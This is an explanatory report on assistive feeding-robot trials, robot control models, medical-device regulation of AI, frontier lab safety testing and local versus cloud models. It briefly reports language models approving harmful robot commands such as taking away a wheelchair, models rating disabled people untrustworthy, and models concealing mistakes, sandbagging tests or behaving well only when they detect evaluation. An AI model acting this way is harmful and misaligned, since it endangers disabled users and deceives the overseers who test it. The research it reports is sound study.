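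The user taps a piece of food on the camera image, the Segment Anything model proposes three outlines, and the user picks one. Because the model doesn't have to recognise the food, the arm can handle foods that nobody trained it on. If the outlines are bad, the user only has to tap again.

To choose a fork movement, the software converts the image of the piece into a list of numbers and scores each of the seven movements:

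score = predicted success + bonus for uncertainty

The bonus is larger for movements the robot has rarely tried on similar food, so it sometimes tries one and learns from the result.

The software then plans a path around the user's body and rejects any path with very large joint rotations. For movements that end near the face, it also adds a virtual wall about 30 centimetres in front of the face. The robot moves from the waiting position to the mouth in a straight line, which the user can easily predict.

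The user can pause the arm in the app or press an emergency stop button within reach. The button matters because some people control their phone by voice or with a mouth joystick, which they can't use while chewing. A safety program also checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected, and the arm stops if the program's "all clear" messages stop for half a second. A fork moving at 12 centimetres a second covers 6 centimetres in that time, so if the force sensor failed when the fork was close to the user's face, the fork might touch the face before the arm stopped.

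### Six meals on campus

In the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Nanavati explains that earlier tests mostly took place in laboratories, where researchers could study one part of the system at a time. In the new study, five participants and the other co-designer, Jonathan Ko, each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room.

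| Person | Bites eaten | Successful pick-ups | Median time per bite | Researcher interventions | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 | 79% | 2 min 26 s | 1 | D |
| P2 | 24 | 65% | 1 min 10 s | 10 | C |
| P3 | 31 | 69% | 1 min 0 s | 7 | F |
| P4 | 30 | 88% | 1 min 10 s | 3 | A+ |
| P5 | 23 | 79% | 1 min 15 s | 1 | B+ |
| Ko | 14 | 78% | 1 min 41 s | 2 | A |

The fork picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts, or 75 percent, slightly below the 80 percent that Nanavati and colleagues consider good enough for practical use, based on earlier research with users. Success depended heavily on the food. The arm picked up grilled chicken on all 13 attempts, but P3's soft strawberries on only 4 of 17. Once food was on the fork, the arm brought it within reach of the mouth 94 percent of the time for P1 and every time for the others.

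These figures don't test the learned choice of fork movement, because the researchers had switched off the learning to make the meals more reliable. The arm used a single fixed movement for almost everything.

Users solved 47 problems themselves through the app, such as a failed movement or an outline around the wrong piece of food. Researchers had to step in another 24 times to straighten the fork, move the plate or restart software. They also fixed faults between meals, so P4 and P5 used the best version.

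Five of the six people said they had felt confident they would stay safe. Everyone rated the robot at least as highly as a caregiver for independence and for letting them choose the next bite. Four of the five participants said speed was the most important thing to improve, which is understandable, since people without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. P3, who gave the F, already fed himself with a 3D-printed tool and thought the robot would be more useful to people who couldn't use one.

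### Ten meals at home

In September 2024, Ko, a patent attorney in Seattle, used the arm at home, according to OPB (2025). He ate ten meals with it in five days, some in his wheelchair and some in bed. Without Ko steering it, the arm picked up at least 80 percent of bites in five of the meals and brought at least 80 percent of bites to his mouth in six.

Light reflecting off Ko's forehead caused false detections by the face detector, so a caregiver put a cap on his head. The detector was still too unreliable, and Ko didn't want the arm to approach his eyes automatically. He found a starting position from which turning one joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, and then turned that joint himself by pressing one button. He could replace the learned face detector this way because the designers had let him steer the arm.

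Ko said that deciding how he ate was "weirdly empowering", even if a meal took three times as long. He could eat while watching television or while a caregiver did the laundry, but not while working, because the robot needed too much of his attention. One caregiver thought the robot was too limited for the food Ko liked. Ko expected caregivers to feed him themselves if setting up the robot took too long.

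Researchers were present at every meal, so the trial doesn't show how well Ko and a caregiver would manage alone. Other home tests are also small. *FEAST* (2025), a system from Cornell University that users can adapt to their needs, fed two people three meals each. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability as the remaining barriers to feeding robots.

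### Failed bites and injuries

Most of the arm's failures were harmless, such as pasta rolling away or strawberries sliding off the fork. Nanavati and colleagues published a log of every failed bite and intervention in the six campus meals, and it records no injuries.

In two frightening moments, the arm began an extremely large, unnecessary swing during a meal. Ko pressed the emergency button during his meal, and the arm stopped at once. During P3's meal, a researcher pressed the button but it didn't register, so a colleague shut down the control software instead. The team later replaced a worn adapter on the button, which shows that even a simple stop button needs maintenance and testing.

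The team then set the software to reject paths with large joint rotations. During P4's meal, the only path the planner could find in time exceeded this limit, and a researcher had to loosen it. A strict limit on movement prevents some dangerous swings but causes more failed bites.

A test of 137 bites without injury is too small to rule out rare accidents, as is Mobilio's test of 14 walks. Someone who eats three meals of 25 bites a day takes about 27,000 bites a year, so even one injury per 10,000 bites would mean two or three injuries a year.

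### Spoons and hot soup

A fork can't pick up soup or yogurt. In *Study in Spoons*, Rainbolt, Sathanur and colleagues (2026) fitted the Washington arm with a spoon and an extra motorised wrist, the *Articutool*. The wrist adjusts the spoon separately from the arm's large movements and helps keep the spoon level.

Switching from a fork to a spoon caused new failures in parts of the system that had worked well. Segment Anything outlined a whole bowl of pecans as one piece, so the spoon kept digging in the same place until it had made a pit. Keeping the spoon level also ruled out many paths. The planner often found no route to the mouth, and the arm sometimes rose above the user's head or reached around the side of the wheelchair.

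Researchers ate with the spoon themselves and showed videos to a man with quadriplegia who had used the fork version. He thought a spoon would be less frightening than a fork, but when he saw the odd movements, he said he "would have kill-switched immediately". He also worried about spills. Limiting the spoon's force would not prevent scalds, because the spoon could tip hot soup into someone's lap without touching them.

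### Robots that fetch and carry

People with paralysis might also want a robot for tasks other than feeding. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes repeated home use of a robot arm on a mobile base. The user controls it through wearable sensors that detect electrical activity in muscles, including signals for movements the person can no longer make. Few robots of this kind have been used repeatedly at home.

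Language models can help such robots adapt to their users. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a model worked out from ordinary speech or text how fast people with paralysis wanted a robot to move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. In the test, a human operator controlled the robot's arm in a simulated kitchen, and the tasks didn't include feeding people or handing them objects, so the test shows little about whether a robot could safely do the work itself.

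### From images and instructions to movements

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is meant to let one robot do many tasks. It receives camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the cup" and usually the robot's current joint positions, and it outputs numbers that control the robot's movements. Engineers usually take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work.

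An early VLA from 2023, RT-2, generated movements as tokens, much as a language model generates words. Many newer ones use a separate network, called an action expert, to produce a short sequence of movements at once. In one common method, it starts with random numbers and corrects them in several steps:

new movements = old movements + step size × correction

The network calculates the correction from the images, the instruction and the movements so far.

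According to *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026), one version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters. Storing them at 16 bits each would take 110 GB, compared with 14 GB for OpenVLA's 7 billion. *SmolVLA* (2025) was intended as an efficient open-source model and was built on a vision-language model with 500 million parameters, or about 1 GB. Its successor, *SmolVLA-MoE*, divides part of the network into specialised sections and uses only some of them at a time, so that one small model can handle several tasks efficiently.

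Google DeepMind also makes VLAs that run on the robot, the first of which Parada (2025) announced in *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*. That model took 250 milliseconds to go from an image to a movement, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device*. The Washington arm's fork travels 3 centimetres in that time, so a feeding robot would still need a faster safeguard in case the user suddenly moved their head.

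Google DeepMind released the second version in July 2026, to selected testers only. Its paper *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares the two versions on robots that were new to both. With the most training data, the new model succeeded 53.3 percent of the time on one robot and 75.6 percent on another, up from 6.7 and 33.3 percent for the old one. Even on the robot where it did better, the new model still failed about a quarter of the time.

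Google DeepMind doesn't expect the VLA to keep people safe by itself either. It says the model has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training data, and it advises customers to add another AI model to judge whether an action is safe, ordinary controllers to limit force and avoid collisions, and hardware safety mechanisms.

#### Factory work and simulated humanoids

Two results from November 2026 show how quickly robot control is improving. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

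Even a general-purpose model that controls a robot well usually relies on a narrower one. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that robot.

Neither of the November results measures safe personal care. Unlike a car part, a person may cough or turn their head, and a simulated robot can't hurt anyone. Both scores count completed tasks, so a robot that scratched someone's cheek before delivering the food could still score a success. A 96 percent success rate would be excellent for a feeding robot if the failures were dropped food, about one piece in a 25-bite meal, but terrible if they were injuries.

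### When a language model judges the instruction

Google DeepMind advises having another model judge safety. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can do that, using written prompts and no physical robot. The study appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025.

*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, from King's College London, describes a test of whether four AI models would accept harmful instructions. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane.

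Hundt and colleagues also tested a model for discrimination. They gave it an unfinished sentence about how far a robot should trust a person, with the options low, medium and high, and compared the probabilities of the options as they changed the person's description. The model rated people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". A care robot that used such a model might treat disabled people worse even if nobody gave it a harmful instruction.

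Promptfoo's *LLM robot bias and violence* lists GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Gemini and Copilot among the models in the study. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about today's models, which may be much better at refusing such requests. The Artificial Analysis test includes a current model, but it measures whether the model can complete a task, and a more capable robot is more dangerous if it accepts a harmful instruction.

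Moving a person's wheelchair can help or harm them. Someone who has just got into bed may want the robot to move it out of the way, but the same movement could strand someone who is about to get up. To tell these cases apart, a model needs information about who gave the instruction and what the person in bed wants. A better refusal rate on written prompts would not show that the model can get this information.

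### Which harms the limits prevent

Fixed speed and force limits work best against collisions. If the face detector mistakes a cheek for a mouth, the speed limit still gives the user time to react and the force limit still stops a hard push, because neither depends on the detector being right.

Even for contact, a force limit is incomplete, because injury also depends on the area over which the force acts:

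pressure = force ÷ area

If the tips of a fork touch a total of 1 square millimetre of skin and the bowl of a spoon touches 100, a force of 1 newton produces 100 times as much pressure with the fork. A push that is harmless on the cheek could also injure an eye. Because the robot arm needs a moment to stop, the force may briefly exceed the limit.

Limits on speed and force do little to prevent choking, because a robot can still offer food slowly and gently to someone who is coughing or hasn't finished the last bite. The Washington arm reduces this risk by letting the user decide when each bite comes. *WAFFLE* (2025) instead uses wearable sensors to estimate the right moment, which could save the user effort but makes the timing depend on a model's accuracy. A force limit also doesn't stop a robot from serving food that is too hot or contains something the user is allergic to.

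Stopping the arm in an emergency is not always safe. If it stops with the fork in someone's mouth, most users can move their head back, but a person who can't move their neck may need help. Researchers have built robots that place food inside the mouth for such people, and these robots should probably be able to withdraw the arm after an emergency stop.

Taking away a mobility aid is the clearest example of a harm that force and speed limits don't prevent, since a robot can move a cane out of reach slowly and with very little force. The Washington arm's automatic programme plans only the movements of a meal, which protects the user from this kind of mistake. A household robot that accepts any instruction lacks this protection, and its maker can't forbid it to touch wheelchairs, because some users will need it to bring them one.

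## How narrow devices and general-purpose models are checked

The engineers behind the Washington feeding arm chose its force limits themselves. Once a company sells a device, a regulator may want evidence that it is safe, and how much evidence depends largely on what the company says the device is for. Before releasing its blood pressure alert in the US, Apple had to show a regulator how often the alert was right. A company that builds an image describer on a general-purpose model may never have to show anyone how often the describer misreads a medicine label.

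### How Apple's hypertension feature got clearance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, received Apple's application in February 2025 and cleared the feature on 11 September. The file it published (FDA, 2025) shows how regulators check a narrow device.

Checking a narrow device starts with its intended use, the maker's formal statement of what the device is for and who may use it. This statement determines whom the testers recruit and what counts as an error. Apple's feature, for example, looks for signs of hypertension in adults aged 22 or over who are not pregnant and have not been diagnosed with the condition. It is not intended to diagnose hypertension or track treatment.

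The next step is to list what could go wrong. FDA had already done this for heart software that flags a single condition for follow-up when it authorised Viz HCM, which looks for a heart muscle disease in electrical recordings of the heart. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* lists four risks and the measures that makers must take against each.

| Risk | Required measures |
|---|---|
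| A false alert or a missed case leads to the wrong diagnosis or treatment | Clinical and technical tests, labelling |
| The model is biased or works poorly for the intended users | Clinical tests, labelling |
| Someone uses it with the wrong hardware or outside the intended group | Software checks, a study of users, labelling |
| People rely on it too much | A study of users, labelling |

Labelling appears in every row, so much of the protection depends on people reading a warning and remembering it.

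FDA also requires that test data come from real patients, be separate from the training data, and cover at least three sites in different places. Makers have to report results for different groups of people. Apple's feature, which catches about 41 percent of cases, exceeded the goals Apple had set in advance. The public summary omits those goals, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

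The file also contains new evidence on repeated false alarms, from a two-year study in which Apple examined six separate 30-day periods for 187 people without hypertension. After adjustment for differences from the main study, about 14 percent got at least one false alert. If each period's errors were independent, the share would have been 1 − 0.923⁶, or 38 percent. So the model's false alerts tend to recur in the same people, and its missed cases probably do too.

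FDA cleared Apple's feature through its 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Apple compared the feature to Viz HCM, which clinicians use in hospitals, and argued that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness. FDA agreed. That seems lenient about the risk of over-reliance, because a doctor who sees no flag from Viz HCM can still examine the patient, while Apple's customers are at home by themselves.

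Clearance also limits what Apple may claim. FDA's rules for this type of device require a warning against skipping follow-up because the device found nothing. After release, Apple has to investigate faults and report deaths or serious injuries that the feature may have contributed to. If a device proves unsafe, the maker corrects or withdraws it in a recall, which FDA can order if necessary. For software, the correction may be an update.

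Incident reports work only if someone connects the harm with the device. If a man has a stroke after a year without alerts from his watch, his family and his doctor may never suspect the watch.

### Updates after clearance

Retraining a model can make it better or worse, but applying to FDA for every new version would be slow. US law therefore lets a device maker include a predetermined change control plan in its application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the expected changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. After FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

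Apple's plan covers retraining, quantization (which can reduce accuracy), new types of input such as the wearer's demographic data, and changes to the rule for sending an alert. Apple has to freeze and test each version of the model before release, so the model can't keep learning on people's wrists. To test the feature on new watch hardware, Apple has participants wear two watches for 30 days and swap them on day 15, so that a difference between wrists isn't mistaken for a difference between watches.

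Apple must show that each new version is not meaningfully worse than the first release, which prevents a gradual decline. If the test allowed a loss of 2 percentage points and compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each pass and together reduce the sensitivity from 41 to 31 percent.

A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. These plans are becoming routine. In June 2026, FDA (2026) created a class of radiology software whose definition includes such a plan.

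### The boundary with wellness products

A company can avoid the whole process by selling a wellness product instead of a medical device. In July 2025 FDA warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that it was marketing its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature without the required clearance, as the National Law Review recounts. Six months later FDA partly retreated from that position, according to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, a wearable can estimate blood pressure without clearance if it meets several conditions:

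- It does not pierce the skin or use technology that would be risky without regulation.
- The company sells it only for wellness purposes, such as fitness or recovery, and not as a substitute for a cleared device.
- It does not refer to a disease or a diagnostic threshold, or prompt the user to take specific medical action.
- The company has validated any figures that resemble clinical readings.

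The product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

Whether a device needs clearance depends more on the wording than on the sensor. Apple's watch shows no blood pressure reading but mentions hypertension, so it needs clearance. A band with a similar light sensor could display a blood pressure reading every morning without clearance. Seeing "118/76" each day may reassure someone even more than getting no alert.

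FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products follow its rules for devices, including the rule on reporting injuries. A company's own tests can be enough to validate its product's readings. FDA cautions in its guidance that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective, but few customers will read the guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) adds that the guidance does not specifically address AI, so developers can't always tell whether it covers their product.

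### The EU's dates

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires an independent body to assess most medical devices of moderate or high risk before sale. AI in a device that needs this assessment generally counts as "high-risk" under the AI Act, which will add duties such as keeping records, managing data quality and making human oversight possible.

The AI Act's duties for medical devices will start later than planned because of an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready first, according to a European Parliament summary. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates for high-risk AI.

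| AI Act rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone high-risk AI, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for makers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties by the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

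Tech Jacks Solutions reported in May that the political agreement behind the amendment did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Makers of these models must document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The AI Act already applies to the model behind a chatbot, but the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to a hearing aid until 2028. The hearing aid's maker does already have to follow the Medical Device Regulation.

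### A standard for personal-care robots

ISO 13482, an international standard published in 2014, covers three kinds of personal-care robot: mobile robots that do household tasks, robots that physically assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. It lists hazards such as moving parts, loss of balance, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot. The designer first tries to remove each hazard, then adds protective functions for what remains, and only then relies on warnings.

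The designer of a feeding robot might first choose a blunt utensil, then limit the force, and finally warn the user about hot food. It makes sense to leave the warning for last because it works only if someone remembers it. Apple's alert relies more on warnings because its main hazard, a missed case, can't be removed with a softer material or a stop button.

The standard does not cover robots that are medical devices, so a feeding arm sold for a medical purpose would have to meet medical-device rules instead. Following an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

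The wrong decisions a robot could make are much easier to list in advance if it only serves meals than if it accepts any instruction, such as a visitor's request to move someone's wheelchair.

### How frontier labs test their models

This problem is extreme for a general-purpose model, since no developer can list everything people will ask it to do. Frontier labs therefore choose a few severe harms and test whether the model could help cause them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also covers harmful manipulation and models that might interfere with people's ability to control them or shut them down.

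The details differ between companies, but a typical assessment for one of these harms goes as follows:

1. The lab defines a threshold, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon.
2. Testers try to get the most out of the model. They may give it tools, expert prompts and extra time, or use a version trained not to refuse.
3. If the model reaches the threshold, the lab adds safeguards, such as filters and tighter security for the model's weights.
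4. Other testers try to get past the safeguards.
5. The lab's leaders decide whether to release the model.

Apple's study measured how often the watch did its intended job, while these tests are meant to find the worst a model can do. If testers don't find a dangerous capability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a better prompt might have revealed it.

Deception makes general-purpose models' test results harder to trust. Testers check whether a model conceals its mistakes, or deliberately does badly on a test to appear less capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that can do this might behave well only when it detects a test. A blood pressure model can't recognise that it is being studied, though it may still do worse at home than in a study.

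The labs also set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them. Outside scrutiny should soon increase in the United States. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are voluntary, whereas selling a medical device without a required clearance is illegal.

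Even an excellent audit of dangerous capabilities would show little about everyday errors. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could still misread the dose on a pill bottle.

### When one company makes the model and another makes the app

Suppose a small company builds an image describer for blind people on a frontier lab's model, which the app reaches over the internet. The company advertises the app for reading menus, letters and labels. Responsibility for checking it would be divided roughly like this:

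| Task | Model's maker | App's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Test for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Yes, under its own framework, and under EU law for the most capable models | No |
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Yes, under EU law | No |
| Test the finished app with blind users | No | Only if the app is a regulated medical device |
| Report injuries | Serious incidents, under EU law for the most capable models | Only if the app is a regulated medical device |
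| Retest the app after the model changes | No | Only if the app is a regulated medical device |

If the app is not a regulated medical device, none of these rules requires either company to measure how often the app gets a dose wrong. The model's maker may not know the app exists, and the app's maker may assume a famous lab has tested its model thoroughly. Consumer law still forbids misleading advertising but does not require testing before sale.

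It isn't always clear whether such an app is a medical device. The FDA's regulations have a category for electronic vision aids, which turn images into sound or touch, but an app that anyone can use to describe photos may not belong in it. If the company claimed the app could check a patient's medicines, the FDA would have a stronger reason to treat it as a device.

EU supervision may also be divided between the AI Office and national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company makes both the system and its general-purpose model. Google's Guided Vision seems to fit that description. If an app uses another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise the app.

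#### FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that generate open-ended output. The paper is not policy, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal guidance could be months or years away.

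FDA suggests judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) relays examples in which suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive. Software for patients may also get a higher risk rating because patients can't check its output. By that reasoning, an app that reads a dose aloud to a blind person would be fairly high-risk, even though it only supplies information.

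The FDA compares its proposed tests to the training of doctors, who qualify without practising on every possible case. The maker would first test the device on a range of skills, including whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose and indicates when it is uncertain. The maker would then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside normal care without showing anyone its output. The riskiest devices might need a full clinical study.

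These tests would apply to the finished device, so a good score for the underlying model would not be enough. The model's maker could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model's training, known failures and planned updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that such a file would not authorise the model for medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its product was safe, possibly with little information about the model inside it.

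A device with a narrow task is easier to check. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model to converse with patients but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision. But MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". Innolitics gives a clearance number and date, so the FDA probably has cleared UpDoc, whether or not it is widely available.

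#### Updates that the app's maker did not choose

Apple decides when to change the model in its hypertension feature. The maker of the image-describing app may not have that control, because the lab can replace the model on its server. The new version might describe scenes better but read curved labels worse, and the app's maker might find out only from complaints.

The FDA has asked for comments on contracts and technical controls that could help. An app's maker could pay for access to a fixed version of the model, or require notice before the model changes. Innolitics suggests rerunning a set of tests every night. If the tests used 500 photos of medicine labels with known correct doses, a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent would add about 25 mistakes, enough to notice. A rise from 5 to 5.5 percent would add only two or three, which could easily be chance.

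Running an open-weight model on the phone would let the app's maker decide when to change it, but the model would probably be less accurate. The maker would not have that control with the phone's built-in model, since Apple updates its on-device model for every app.

### The case for lighter rules

The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, wants a lighter process for products that screen for conditions such as high blood pressure, if they meet accuracy and reliability standards. Both have a financial interest in lighter rules, but delay can also harm patients. By Apple's own forecast,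 delaying its feature by a year would have left more than a million people without a warning.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, would do much of the checking after release instead of before. It argues that a study before sale can bankrupt a small company and tests only one version of the product, while monitoring can continue for as long as people use it. The FDA is similarly considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards.

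Monitoring finds only the errors that someone notices. Hearing-aid wearers complain when voices sound metallic, which is useful evidence. But a blind person who hears the wrong dose stated confidently has no reason to complain, and neither does someone whose watch has missed their high blood pressure. A maker that counted complaints would conclude that both products worked well.

To address this, the FDA suggests having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. This would find many of the misread labels, but the maker would have to collect users' photos, some of them private, and an app that runs entirely on the phone normally doesn't send photos to the maker. Strong privacy therefore makes monitoring after sale less effective, so testing before sale becomes more important.

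Users also need a way to contest errors, which is hard with the hypertension feature because wearers never see their scores. An image describer could save each photo with its answer, on the phone if the user prefers, so that a pharmacist or a friend could check the answer later.

Lighter rules make the most sense where users can notice a mistake and easily correct it. A sleep tracker that is wrong by half an hour probably doesn't need clearance. An app that reads medicine labels to blind people should have to pass a test on real labels before sale, even if its maker calls it a general-purpose assistant.

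## Whether small-device AI offsets the competition among frontier labs

Small-device AI could weaken the competition among frontier labs by replacing their models for many users, drawing away money and skilled people, or giving governments a safer goal than general superhuman AI. Each needs separate evidence. A model on a laptop might answer most people's questions without costing the labs much revenue, and a government might prefer narrow tools for safety reasons even if investors ignored them.

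### How many queries local models can answer

The best evidence on replacement comes from *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study by Stanford University's Hazy Research group. It tested more than 20 "local" models, meaning models that a powerful personal computer can run, on about a million queries. About half the queries were real English-language prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. Nearly all the others were reasoning questions in subjects such as maths and physics, and the remaining 38,500 were multiple-choice exam questions. Each query was a single request with no follow-up.

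At least one local model gave an adequate answer to 88.7 percent of the queries. The best single model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, adequately answered 71.3 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the best local model of 2023.

The standard for an adequate answer depended on the type of query. For multiple-choice questions, software checked the chosen option. For reasoning questions, an AI judge compared the answer with a stored one. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so the judge compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model made by Alibaba, and accepted any reply that won or tied. No users rated the replies. The researchers name GPT-4o as the judge in one part of the paper and Qwen3-235B in another. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it compared other models' replies with its own.

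| Type of query | Number | Best single local model | At least one local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts | 500,000 | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| Reasoning questions | 500,000 | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| General exam questions | 12,000 | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Graduate-level exam questions | 26,500 | 51.5% | 77.0% |

The 88.7 percent figure is too high because it counts a query as answered correctly if any of the local models got it right. To match it, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The models were not guessing, and most of the queries were not multiple-choice, but this shows how much a large group of models can inflate the result.

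The 71.3 percent figure is more useful. But it is roughly the plain average of the four rows, so the exam questions count for half of it despite being less than 4 percent of the queries. If every query counted equally, the best model would score about 76 percent.

A model described as "local" can also be too large for a phone. GPT-OSS-120B has 120 billion parameters, which take up 60 GB at 4 bits each, and the researchers ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits answered 38 percent of a smaller set of queries correctly and took about 37 seconds per query.

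The case for replacement is strongest for everyday chat. By the same judging method, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well on the ChatGPT prompts as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and better than GPT-5. The judge may have failed to recognise the better replies, but many ordinary requests probably don't need a frontier model. On the reasoning questions, though, GPT-5 was 18 points ahead.

#### The 2026 update

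Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026) reviewed this work in May in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*. They repeated the 2025 percentages without measuring new ones, so these figures do not show the share that today's local models can handle. They say chat and simple information retrieval are "nearly saturated locally", but the cloud still has the advantage in coding and web browser tasks. They call local and cloud computing "complements, not substitutes".

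The gap is larger for work with many steps. Snorkel AI, a company co-founded by the head of the Stanford group, reports that local models trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points on long documents, long-term planning and tasks that require tools. In the Stanford group's own small test of such work, the best model on the Mac completed 14 percent of general-assistant tasks and 38 percent of command-line tasks. The test included no closed frontier model.

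### Why a share of queries is not a share of value

Almost half of the ChatGPT prompts in the study were about arts, entertainment, sport or media, and fewer than 2 percent were about the work of doctors and other health practitioners. Counting queries gives a request for a limerick the same weight as a request to find a fault in a hospital's software.

Suppose a company sends 100 queries to an AI system. A local model can handle 89 of them, worth 10 cents each to the company, and the other 11 are worth $20 each. The local model then supplies only $8.90 of the $228.90 in value, or about 4 percent. These values are invented, and the queries the local model can't handle need not be the more valuable ones, but the study did not measure what any answer was worth.

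Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to connect their results to the economy by multiplying a model's accuracy in each occupational category by the output of the matching part of the US economy. For GPT-OSS-120B on chat prompts, this gave $20.3 trillion, or 70 percent of American GDP. For a larger model on reasoning questions, it gave 23 percent. An estimate that changes this much with the choice of questions is weak evidence about the economy. Much of an industry's output, such as a farm's wheat, also doesn't come from answering questions. The researchers describe the figures as upper bounds.

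Frontier labs' income probably depends heavily on the queries that local models handle worst. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue depends mainly on how much customers use its models. A coding agent that works for an hour generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question about a recipe. If someone switches from a free chatbot to a model on a laptop, the lab loses a user but no subscription.

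Local models could even help the labs. Saad-Falcon and Narayan argue that demand is growing faster than cloud capacity, so moving easy queries to people's own computers would free servers for hard ones. In a simulation of 80 million queries a day, sending the easier ones to small models on Macs cut costs by 59 percent, even when the software choosing between models was right only 80 percent of the time. But most of the savings came from using smaller models, because Macs are less energy-efficient than data-centre chips at running the same model. A frontier lab could therefore make many of the same savings by running small models on its own servers.

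### Money and talent

Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company disclosed this on 2 November in a filing for its stock-market listing. About $448 billion falls before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht, or a little over $100 billion a year. Some payments run until 2045, and $213.8 billion is conditional or cancellable, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

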